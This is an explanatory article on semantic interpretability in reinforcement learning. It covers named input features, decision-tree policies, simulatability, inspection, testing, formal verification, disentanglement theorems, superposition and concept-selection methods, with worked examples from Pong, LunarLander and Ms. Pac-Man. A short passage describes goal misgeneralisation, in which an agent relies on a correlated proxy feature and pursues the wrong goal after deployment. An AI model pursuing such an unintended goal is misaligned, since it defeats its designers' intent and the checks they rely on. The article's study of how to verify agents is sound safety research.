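# Semantic interpretability in reinforcement learning: human-understandable input features and the verification of agent decisions

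## What semantic interpretability and verification mean for a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot simulator and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. In most modern agents, training does this by adjusting a neural network, which can play a game very well even though a person inspecting it sees only thousands of unnamed numbers.

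Semantic interpretability is the degree to which people can state an agent's features and decisions in concepts they already use, such as ball, paddle, speed or wall. Researchers want it largely for a practical reason. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (Li et al., 2025) calls it crucial for safety and for preventing unintended harmful actions, and describes the resulting agents as verifiable. Calling an agent verifiable claims more than calling it readable. Whether the claim is true depends on what "interpretable" and "verifiable" mean, and researchers use both words loosely.

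### States, actions, reward and value

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the environment can be in) and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, and a reward function attaches a number to each state and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards:

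$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.99, the setting Li and colleagues used, a point scored 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point scored now.

The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The further V(s) lies above the lowest Q(s, a), the more return the agent can lose by choosing a wrong action in that state. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use this gap as an optional weight when they train a simple policy to copy a complex one, so that the copy is most accurate where errors would lose the most return.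 A person with time to check only a few of an agent's decisions could use the same gap to choose which ones to check.

An agent often does not observe the state itself. Consider an agent that plays Pong, the video game in which each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. It receives the screen as 84 by 84 grey values. A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so the agent's designers stack the last four frames, which makes 28,224 numbers. A neural network turns these into a shorter list of numbers, then perhaps another, and finally into "up", "down" or "stay". The numbers in the middle are the network's latent representation, which is learned in training without anyone naming what each number stands for.

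The second agent receives four numbers: the height of the ball, the height of the paddle, the horizontal distance between them and the ball's vertical speed. It moves the paddle down if the ball is more than 3 pixels below it, moves the paddle up if the ball is more than 3 pixels above it, and otherwise keeps it still. Each input is a named feature, which means it stands for a concept people use. A component called the extractor has to compute these features from the screen. A reader can see that the rule ignores the horizontal distance and the ball's speed, and may wonder whether a fast ball will get past the paddle. Nobody could learn which inputs the first agent ignores by looking at its weights.

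### Two conditions, and how each can hold alone

Li and colleagues define semantic interpretability as the extent to which people can understand and explain a model's features, decisions or internal representations in human terms. In their account, it requires both intelligible inputs and a decision-making model whose rationale people can follow. Their system uses a vision-language model, a network that handles pictures and text together, to choose the named features. It then trains a decision tree policy on them, which applies nested yes-or-no tests to the features and has an action or a simple formula at each end point.

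Readable rules that test meaningless inputs are easy to find. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) used distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate a more complex one, to fit decision trees to the behaviour of agents controlled by neural networks. For the Atari games, a neural network first compressed the screen into 16 numbers, F1 to F16, and the tree tested those. In one Ms. Pac-Man decision, F13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so the tree branches right. F7 is 0.00, which is below 1.97, so it branches left. F11 is 11.71, which is below 20.08, so it branches left again and selects action 7. A reader can follow these steps but cannot tell from them whether a ghost was near.

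Qian and colleagues also had a language model put such decisions into English. The resulting explanation was that the agent took action 7 because F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 fell below theirs. The translation added no meaning because the features themselves had none, and Qian and colleagues list this loss of meaning among their method's limitations.

The same method applied to LunarLander, a simulated Moon landing, gives a very different result, because that environment supplies eight physical quantities: two for position, two for velocity, the craft's angle, its rate of turn and a contact sensor on each leg. Here the path reads: the craft is moving downward at 0.58, which is faster than 0.05; it is not turning beyond the threshold; it is descending faster than 0.1; fire the main engine. The tree has the same form and the path has the same length. Only the inputs changed,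 and a reader can now agree or object. (The printed trees stop at three levels. The trees that Qian and colleagues scored are the full ones, so the version one can read is not quite the version whose results they report.)

The opposite failure combines named inputs with an unreadable rule. If the second Pong agent's four numbers are fed to a small neural network with 64 units in its middle layer and three outputs, the action depends on 515 weights and offsets. The first step already mixes "ball height" with the other inputs into 64 weighted sums. Li and colleagues trained networks of this type on the same named features as their trees and classed them as uninterpretable. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried writing out such a network as a decision aid for people in cart-pole,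 the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The aid was "exceptionally complicated" even though the network had no middle layer.

A network with no middle layer is a set of weighted sums, which Qian and colleagues count as directly readable when the sums are over named quantities. So researchers disagree about where the second condition stops holding. Li and colleagues relied on the agents' scores and an earlier human study of similar trees. They did not measure how well people understood the trees in their own study, so their work does not settle this disagreement.

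### What counts as a named feature

Several other properties can be mistaken for naming, such as having few features. The 16 features in Ms. Pac-Man replace tens of thousands of pixel values, but none of them has a meaning anyone can state.

Sparsity, the use of only a few of the available inputs, makes a model easier to interpret when the inputs are table columns that already have a meaning, but not when they are pixels in an image. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

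People can understand a saliency map, which colours the parts of the screen that most influenced a decision. But Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that such a map shows that a region mattered without showing why. A bright patch over the Pong ball could mean that the policy tracks the ball's height, its speed, or only whether it is on the left half of the screen. They conclude that interpretable policies need states made of meaningful objects rather than pixels, and Li and colleagues built on the same premise a year later.

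A plain-language name may not be enough to make a feature interpretable. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) describe working with child-welfare screeners who used a simple linear model with over 400 hand-made features, all worded in ordinary language. Most of the confusion and distrust they saw came from the features rather than the model. One expert could not see why having two parents with missing dates of birth should lower a child's risk score. Zytek and colleagues therefore split "interpretable feature" into separate properties. A feature is readable if its name uses words the user knows ("x12" fails), understandable if it refers to a real quantity people can reason about, and meaningful if users have reason to think it bears on the outcome. It is trackable if users can trace its value back to the raw data, and simulatable if they could recompute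 that value themselves. Zytek and colleagues drew on experience with tabular data and set images aside as a separate problem.

Trackability deserves the most attention for agents that work from images. In one of Li and colleagues' test environments, a grid world, the agent must walk to a red ball. When no ball is in view, the features for the object's position take the default values 0 and −5. A separate feature records whether an object exists, but a reader who looks only at the features named as positions will picture a ball that isn't there. Zytek and colleagues encountered the same problem with satellite operators, who wanted filled-in sensor values marked as such.

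### Simulatability

Readable rules are usually judged by simulatability, a criterion from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. Lipton wrote about prediction models, but the idea applies directly to a policy, where simulatability is how easily a person can work through the policy by hand and arrive at its action. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines the term in nearly the same words and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

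Lipton also distinguished the time it takes to compute a single output from the time it takes to read the whole model. A full decision tree ten levels deep has 1,023 tests, but any single decision passes through only ten of them. The difference matters for safety because explaining why the agent just moved down requires reading only those ten tests, while checking whether it will ever do something terrible may require reading all 1,023. Kohler and colleagues apply both measures to policies in their 2025 evaluation, using computing time and file size as stand-ins for human effort.

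It follows that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable. Lipton makes this point about linear models, rule lists and decision trees, and argues that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a very deep tree. Besides simulatability, he describes decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation and so rules out models with anonymous features. Of Li and colleagues' two conditions, the requirement for intelligible inputs comes from decomposability, and the requirement for a rule that people can follow is mostly simulatability. The Ms. Pac-Man path above meets the rule requirement but not the input requirement.

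### Reading the policy and reading about the policy

The second Pong agent's rule directly determines how the paddle moves, so it accurately describes how the agent decides. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, so it can misdescribe the agent's decisions. Lipton describes a 2016 system in which one model chose actions in a game and another, trained on human players' remarks, gave reasons for those actions in words. These reasons could sound plausible without describing how the first model chose.

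*Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) trains decision trees directly by reinforcement learning, so the readable representation is also the policy that performs the task. Distilled trees, which are trained to imitate an opaque policy, are harder to classify. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats both learning a readable policy from scratch and distilling one from an opaque policy as ways to get an interpretable policy. For safety, though, it matters whether the tree or the original network controls the agent. If the tree replaces the network, reading it shows how the agent makes decisions, but if the network stays in control, the tree is only a post-hoc explanation, and its errors can mislead the reader about what the agent will do.

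Those errors can be large. In one LunarLander experiment, Qian and colleagues' tree chose the same action as the original network in 78.0% of states, while a competing formula did so in 73.0%. Yet when each controlled the lander, the tree earned 45.6% of the network's return and the formula earned 198.4%. Agreement on individual decisions was a poor guide to how the imitation would behave. Growing the tree until it matches the network would reduce the errors, but Kohler and colleagues noted in 2024 that trees which imitate neural networks often have to grow so deep that people can no longer understand them.

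### Three things people call verification

Li and colleagues illustrate their claim that the trees are verifiable with individual decisions. In one, the agent has a wall to its left, open floor ahead and an object in view, and the tree sends it forward. This is verification by inspection, in which a person looks at the feature values, follows the path through the tree and judges whether the action makes sense. It requires feature names the person understands, values they can compare with the screen, and a path short enough to follow.

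Testing, by contrast, means running the policy on many cases and counting what goes wrong. It places no requirements on the features; Kohler and colleagues' 2025 evaluation scores trees, formulas and neural networks alike by their average reward over 100 episodes. Named features can still help testers choose which cases to try ("fast balls into the bottom corner") and describe the failures. Testing does not show how the policy behaves in cases nobody tried.

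Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a policy satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. For the second Pong agent, the property might be that the paddle moves down whenever the ball is more than 3 pixels below it. An 84-pixel screen allows only 7,056 combinations of ball height and paddle height, and reading the agent's rule is enough to check them all. Before anyone can prove this property for the first agent, someone must specify which combinations of 28,224 grey values show a ball more than 3 pixels below a paddle, which amounts to writing an extractor.

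A proof therefore needs named quantities in which to state the property. A readable rule is less necessary because software can also prove properties of neural networks, although Kohler and colleagues point out that this software differs so much from the software for trees that comparing their speeds reveals little. A proof about the rule also does not check whether the features are correct. If the extractor reports the wrong height for the ball, the paddle moves the wrong way even though the theorem still holds. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) did not have to address this problem in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* because they tested their provable programs only in environments that supply symbolic inputs. The problem does arise for Li and colleagues, whose agents start from images.

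The three kinds of check can give conflicting results for the same policy, as another of Qian and colleagues' LunarLander results shows. They fitted a single weighted sum of the eight named quantities and rounded it to the number of an action: 0 for nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. In their worked example, the craft descends at 0.17 and the sum is 2.02, which rounds to 2, so the main engine fires. An inspector would approve of that decision. In testing, however, the formula's return was −258.1% of the original policy's, and the lander crashed.

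The published coefficients let anyone find a fault that the worked example doesn't show. If the craft falls at 0.40 instead of 0.17 and every other number stays the same, the sum rises to 2.64, which rounds to 3, so the agent fires a side engine instead of the main one. A reader could find this case with a calculator, and a prover would have found it if given the property "a faster fall never switches the main engine off", which nobody could have stated in terms of F1 to F16.

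### The chain from named inputs to prevented harm

The safety case for semantic interpretability is a chain of four claims:

1. The policy acts on named inputs, and their values match the world.
2. The rule that turns those inputs into actions is one a person can read.
3. Because of this, someone can state in the same terms what the agent must or must not do, and establish whether the policy complies.
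4. Someone does so, recognises the violation as an error, and corrects the agent before it causes harm.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. If an extractor mistakes a digit of the score for the ball, the first claim is false, but the rule is still readable. A decision tree with a thousand named tests satisfies the first claim but is hard to read, which weakens the second. The third claim also requires that the available feature names can describe the harm. The second Pong agent has no feature for the opponent, so no one can write a rule about the opponent using its features.

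The fourth claim is partly about people. Rudin and colleagues hold that an interpretable model lets users decide whether to trust it but does not itself create trust, and that users may decide wrongly. They also hold that interpretability is unnecessary for decisions a person can verify or modify afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart in a scan. Nobody can do this for an agent that acts many times a second, so someone with enough time and the authority to hold the agent back has to read its model before deployment.

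## Theoretical reasons why learned features need not match human concepts

A network that plays Pong well must respond to the ball somehow, but nothing in ordinary training guarantees that any one neuron (a single number in the latent representation) tracks the ball's height. If one did, a person could find it and label it, which would save a lot of work.

### Reward does not fix the coordinates

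Suppose a lunar lander's network computes two named features, the craft's distance to the right of the landing pad (x₁ = 3) and its rate of turn (x₂ = −1). The last layer multiplies them by the weights w = (1, 2) and adds the results, giving a score of 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The agent fires a side engine whenever the score is above zero.

Now rotate both pairs of numbers clockwise by 45 degrees. The features become z = (1.41, −2.83), the weights become w′ = (2.12, 0.71), and the score is still 1, apart from rounding. The same happens for every input, because a rotation R preserves lengths and angles:

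$$w'^\top z = (Rw)^\top (Rx) = w^\top R^\top R\,x = w^\top x$$

The rotated lander fires its engine at the same moments and earns the same reward. But z₁ is now 0.71 × (position + rate of turn) and z₂ is 0.71 × (rate of turn − position), and people have no word for either quantity.

Rotating by any other angle works equally well, so infinitely many networks behave identically. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about any invertible linear transformation, provided the next layer's weights undo it. Reward depends only on what the agent does, so it is the same for the named and rotated versions. The usual additions to the training objective don't reliably help either. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 5 in both versions. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights does distinguish them, but here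 it favours the rotated version, whose sum is 2.83 compared with 3 for the named one.

However, this argument does not cover layers that apply an activation function to each neuron separately, as many do. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If we add ReLU to the example and the lander has the features (−1, 3) in the named coordinates, ReLU turns these into (0, 3) and the score is 6. The rotated features are (1.41, 2.83), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the score is 5 and the two landers no longer behave alike.

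Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, identified the transformations a network can compensate for despite its activation function. For ReLU, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) summarises the result, one can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. *Relative Representations* (2024) gives a similar limit for the GELU and sigmoid activation functions. A neuron that tracks speed still tracks speed after being reordered or rescaled. Godfrey and colleagues speculated that this may justify the common practice of studying individual neurons. Experiments in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) varied the axes that the activation function singles out, and traced the alignment of representations with those axes to the activation function itself.

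A feature that lines up with an axis may still not match a human concept. With ReLU, a finished network's activations can't be rotated freely without changing what it computes, but ReLU does not determine which solution training reaches. Elhage and colleagues warn that features often fail to lie along the special axes even in layers that have them.

### Recovering the factors without labels

Even if the network still contains the named features in mixed form, an algorithm may be unable to separate them without labels or further assumptions. A representation is disentangled when a change in one underlying factor of the scene, such as the lander's angle, changes only one number in the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no algorithm can find such a representation from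 unlabelled observations of arbitrary data unless it makes further assumptions.

Their theorem assumes at least two factors z that vary independently of each other, a process that turns those factors into observations such as images, and an algorithm that sees only the observations. Under these conditions there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u)$$

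The left-hand condition means that every entry of f(z) depends on every factor, so f mixes the factors completely. The right-hand condition means that f(z) has the same distribution as z.

Suppose an algorithm has found a representation that separates the factors z perfectly. An alternative description generates the same images from mixed factors f(z), by inverting f and then running the original process. Changing one of the mixed factors changes all of the original ones, so a representation that is disentangled under one description is entangled under the other. Both descriptions predict the same images with the same frequencies, so the algorithm cannot determine from the images alone which description is right.

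When the factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, f can be the 45-degree rotation from the lander example, because a round cloud of points looks the same after it is rotated. Uniformly distributed factors form a square, which looks different after that rotation, but the theorem gives a more complicated f for that case too.

Locatello and colleagues backed the proof with an experiment on more than 12,000 models, across six methods and seven data sets, with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. They also noted that the theorem does not make the task impossible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Their follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020),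 adds that some models may naturally converge on the true factors.

The theorem is also an awkward fit for reinforcement learning. An agent sees frames in order and takes actions that affect what it sees next, so it has more to go on than a pile of unlabelled images. Researchers have since proved that several kinds of extra information or structure are enough:

- **Supervision.** Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out when partial labels, or pairs of images that someone has matched or ranked on a factor, guarantee disentanglement. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) gets around the impossibility result with pairs of observations that share some of their factors.
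- **Interventions.** If someone changes one factor and leaves the rest alone, most of the mixed descriptions stop fitting the data. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) lists interventions, multiple environments and auxiliary variables as the usual remedies, though its own proof needs none of them when the hidden factors are discrete and its other assumptions hold.
- **Time structure.** *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a result for agents that practise many different skills without reward and learn to tell from successive observations which skill is in use.
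- **Assumptions about how factors produce observations.** If the mixing is linear and the factors do not follow bell curves, a classical method called independent component analysis (ICA) can separate them, as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) recounts. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) needs no assumption about statistical independence and requires instead that the factors act on the observation through independent mechanisms.

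These guarantees are often weaker than they sound. The skill-learning paper counts factors as recovered if they are right up to a simple transformation such as a linear map. A 45-degree rotation is a linear map, so each learned feature can still be a mixture of two factors. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) needs weaker assumptions because it recovers only the factors that matter to the task. Those may be the wrong factors for a safety check, since unintended harms are often ones that the designers left out of the reward. Even perfect recovery yields the factors of the process that generated the data, and people may not have words for them.

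The most direct supervision is to label the features, as designers do when they build an extractor to output the ball's height. This determines the coordinates of the representation, but someone has to choose them.

### Superposition

The discussion so far has assumed that the network has at least as many dimensions as features. The superposition hypothesis, as stated in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that networks encode far more features than their latent representations have dimensions. If so, the features cannot each have their own neuron.

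Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n made-up features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature in h, and b is a list of offsets. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with errors on important features counting for more. One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important in directions at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen. As features became active less often,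 the network represented more of them by letting their directions overlap.

When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it also look slightly active, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. If features seldom occur together, interference causes less error than dropping them would. ReLU can remove interference that comes out negative, and without ReLU, overlap never has a net benefit.

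*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one number. In Ms. Pac-Man, f₁ might be 1 when a ghost is next to the player, and f₂ might be 1 when fruit is on the screen. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂, then reads the ghost from ReLU(h) and the fruit from ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless the two features are present together. Then h is 0, the same as when neither is present, and the network misses both. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of frames, both occur in one frame in 10,000. The expected squared error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for a network that stores only the ghost and always reports no fruit.

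A person watching h would see a number that goes up for ghosts and down for fruit. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. If superposition is the cause, rotating the coordinates can't give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes.

The toy model suggests that rare dangers may be hard to find among an agent's learned features. A feature that matters in nearly every frame, such as the height of a Pong ball, tends to get its own direction, while a hazard that appears once in 10,000 frames tends to overlap with other features or not be represented. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare features usually get. In reinforcement learning, training favors a cleaner direction for a hazard only if the hazard reduces the agent's reward enough.

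Since 2022, theoretical work has turned to how many neurons superposition needs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) places this number far above the number of features active at once and far below the total number of features. According to Shi and colleagues' survey, if at most k of d features are active at once, recovering them all with a single linear readout requires a width that grows roughly with k², while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only about k log(d/k). In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the two events are, so a simple linear test can miss a feature that the network represents.

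Computing with features also requires a wider network than storing them. A layer can store N binary features in a width proportional to log N. But a network of fixed depth and precision needs a width of at least about √(N log N) if it must be able to compute any ordered list of N features, each the logical AND of a pair of inputs drawn from a given set of pairs. Because a policy has to compute with its features, the storage figures overstate how many it can use.

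It is much less clear how far superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in real networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) concludes from the toy models only that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations". Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation alone also makes neurons polysemantic, even when the network has enough dimensions for every feature, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes another cause, in which random starting weights can place several features on one neuron and training then reinforces this arrangement even though performance doesn't require it.

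Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely using its neurons as using the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split superposed features apart. Individual neurons may therefore be more useful to inspect than the theory suggests.

Superposition seems less likely in game-playing agents than in language models. The toy model's training penalises it for every important feature it fails to reconstruct, whereas an agent loses nothing by discarding information that does not affect its return. A Pong agent with hundreds of neurons and half a dozen quantities to track has little need for those quantities to share neurons, although random starting weights could still cause them to.

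### When two quantities move together in training

If no activation function intervenes, rotating a network's internal representation and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate leaves its behavior unchanged on every input. Correlated features matter more for safety, because networks that rely on different ones can behave alike in training but differently afterwards.

Suppose an agent acts when the score w₁a + w₂b is positive. Its designers want it to rely on feature a, but features a and b are equal in every state it meets in training. The score in those states equals (w₁ + w₂)a, so the weights affect behaviour only through their sum. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) therefore all lead to the same actions, states and return. If the deployed agent then meets a state with a = 3 and b = −1, these weights give scores of 3, −1, 1 and 11, and an agent that learned to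 rely on b alone will fail to act. More training of the same kind could not have prevented this, because a and b would have been equal in every additional state.

The learning algorithm breaks the tie in a way unrelated to what the designers wanted. Weight decay favours an even split between a and b when they have the same scale. But if b's values are ten times larger, so that b = 10a, the smallest weights that produce the same scores are 1/101 for a and 10/101 for b, and b supplies 99% of the score. An object might therefore dominate a policy merely because it is larger or brighter on the screen.

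Correlations in real environments are rarely perfect. If a and b disagree in one state in a thousand, and the wrong choice there loses one point, an agent that relies on a earns on average only 0.001 points more per decision than one that relies on b. Ordinary variation between episodes can easily hide a difference that small. Random exploration helps by producing unusual states, but a competent agent stops visiting many of them. Once a lander has learned to stay upright, for example, it collects little further evidence about what matters when it is tilted.

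If the agent stays competent after a and b come apart but pursues the wrong one, the result is goal misgeneralisation: it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. (Atari Pong has a real case, told later with the experiments that exposed it.)

Work on recovering factors faces the same obstacle. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that factors are recoverable if each affects the observation in its own independent way and every combination of their values can occur. The paper uses altitude and temperature as a pair of concepts, and a data set in which every high place is cold would break the second condition. A network with limited capacity may not even represent such correlated features separately. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which correlated features have similar directions because each helps to reconstruct the other.

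Naming features a and b does not determine which one a decision tree will test. If the two agree throughout training, the tree can test either without losing reward. But names let a reader see that the tree tests b, and object before a case arises where a and b differ.

### What the arguments do not prove

All these arguments show that networks with nameless or unintended features can earn as much reward, or nearly as much, as networks with the features people would choose. They do not show how often training produces such networks. Even if infinitely many solutions are equally good, a learning algorithm does not select among them at random, so it might still reach one with human concepts every time.

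Separate training runs tend to produce similar representations. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls this stability surprising, but distinguishes consistency between runs from agreement with the true factors behind the data. Several networks could all learn the same mixture of factors, even if that mixture matches no concept people have a name for. The paper proves that, with additional assumptions about how the data arise, consistent representations also agree with the true factors, and that applying independent component analysis (ICA) to the learned representation can then separate those factors.

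The arguments also do not show that a network lacks a concept just because no individual neuron matches it. The rotated lander state still contains all the information about position and rate of turn, which anyone who knew the angle could recover by reversing the rotation. Only empirical tests can establish whether a particular trained agent represents a particular concept and whether it acts on it.

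## Which named features an agent needs in theory, and when the names mislead

Designers can choose named features themselves, instead of accepting whatever features training produces, and build a concept bottleneck, in which the policy receives no information about the input beyond those features. Papers on this design call a named feature a concept. The agent will perform badly if the designers leave out something important, but nobody will be able to read a policy that uses hundreds of features.

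*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes a criterion for this choice. Each concept is a yes-or-no question about the state, and it is decision-relevant if dropping it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions. Suppose an agent must fetch a key before it can open a door. "Does the agent hold the key?" is decision-relevant because the agent should walk towards the key if the answer is no and towards the door if it is yes.

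### The cost of a missing concept

To measure how much a confusion matters, Raman and colleagues compare the Q-values of two states s and s′, which are the returns the agent can expect after each action. The Q-distance between the states is the largest gap for any single action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

A set of concepts g gives some states identical answers, and the policy cannot tell those states apart. The abstraction error ε is the largest Q-distance between any two of them:

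$$\varepsilon(g) = \max_{s,s'\,:\,g(s)=g(s')} D_{s,s'}$$

If the Q-values are those of the best possible policy, a theorem that Abel and colleagues proved in 2016 limits the damage. From any starting state, the best policy's value V* exceeds the value of the policy built on the concepts by at most

$$V^{*}(s) - V^{g}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This bound is very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so no policy can fall short of the best one by more than 10. The bound comes to 200ε, which is uninformative unless ε is below 0.05. With γ = 0.99, ε has to be below 0.005.

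Raman and colleagues illustrate the criterion with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, stay or move right, and each time step earns 1 point in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. The agent may use only one concept. With "is the number even?", it can stay on odd numbers and move on even ones, which is the best possible policy. If γ = 0.9, the return is 10 from states 1 and 3, and 9 from states 2 and 4, where the agent must move before it can earn a reward. The average return is 9.5 if every starting state is equally likely.

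The other concept, "is the number divisible by 3?", is true only in state 3, so the agent can't tell states 1, 2 and 4 apart. It should stay in state 1 and move in states 2 and 4, but it has to do the same thing in all three. Its best option is to keep stepping in one direction until it reaches state 3. An agent that starts in state 1 then leaves a reward it could have kept collecting, and the average return falls to 9.1.

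The parity concept has an abstraction error of 0. The error for divisibility is 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2. For this error the bound allows a loss of 380, but the real loss is never more than 0.9. The gap is partly because ε counts differences that don't affect the choice of action. Merging two states that have the same best action causes no loss, even if their Q-values are very different.

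### Decision-Relevant Selection

The algorithm that Raman and colleagues built on this idea, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts from a bank of candidate concepts, which people or a language model have written, and a policy that someone has already trained, with estimates of its Q-values. It then works as follows:

1. Run the existing policy, record the states it visits, and treat states that agree on every concept in the bank as one state. The bank for Pong had 228 concepts, which allow 2²²⁸ combinations of answers, but 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951.
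2. Compute the Q-distance for every pair of these states, and note the pairs in which the existing policy acts differently.
3. Search for at most k concepts that minimise the total Q-distance of the pairs that still look alike. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the policy acts differently. If no set can do this, lower the requirement by five percentage points and search again.
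4. Train a new policy on the chosen concepts alone.

Finding the set of concepts with the highest return is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but DRS took under ten minutes in the environments tested.

Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version of their algorithm finds the smallest possible ε. This version has no 75% requirement and must separate pairs in order of Q-distance, largest first. They dropped the ordering after it lowered performance in CartPole, so the guarantee does not cover the algorithm they tested. They also prove that if every estimated Q-value is within η of the true one, the errors add at most 4η to ε. With γ = 0.9, this raises the bound by up to 800η, so even with a perfect set of concepts, the Q-values must be accurate to about 0.01 for the bound to be informative.

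The experiments used pole balancing (CartPole), a key-and-door grid world (MiniGrid), the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and Glucose, a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. DRS could keep a quarter of the concepts in each bank, such as 3 of 12 in CartPole and 11 of 44 in MiniGrid. The comparison methods chose concepts at random, by how much their values varied, or by how well they explained differences in Q-values.

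| Environment | DRS against the best rival, true concept values | DRS against the best rival, after simulated corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% better | 40% better |
| MiniGrid | 28% better | 87% better |
| Pong | worse | 4% better |
| Boxing | 5% better | 0.5% better |
| Glucose | 44% better | not tested |

These percentages compare scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and some scores were low. In CartPole, no policy with two concepts scored above 38. The MiniGrid agent can only turn and walk forward, so it needs its facing direction as an input. DRS kept on average three of the four direction concepts, while the competing methods based on variation and Q-values left them out.

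Raman and colleagues describe their results as covering "real-world healthcare environments", but Glucose is a single simulator. They set the ends of the Glucose scale according to how the policies performed, which affects any percentage computed from it. They report a gain of 131% with ten concepts in the appendix but 44% in the main results, apparently for the same setting, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

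A program stood in for a person and corrected a random half of the concepts to their true values. In every environment except CartPole, the extractors and policies had little training, to leave room for improvement. DRS had the highest reward both before and after correction. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised DRS's score by only 7%, so most of its 40% lead came from the initial choice of concepts. The paper has a theorem that sets with a lower ε do at least as well at every level of correction, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions that a lower ε means a higher return when all concepts are correct and that the ranking of concept sets stays the same as accuracy changes.

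How often an agent uses a concept is a poor guide to the concept's importance. *Prism* (2026) studied a Go-playing agent whose "concepts" are unnamed clusters of states. Playing a random move whenever the most common cluster was active, in 33.0% of states, lowered the agent's win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Doing the same for a cluster active in only 15.4% of states lowered the win rate to 51.8%.

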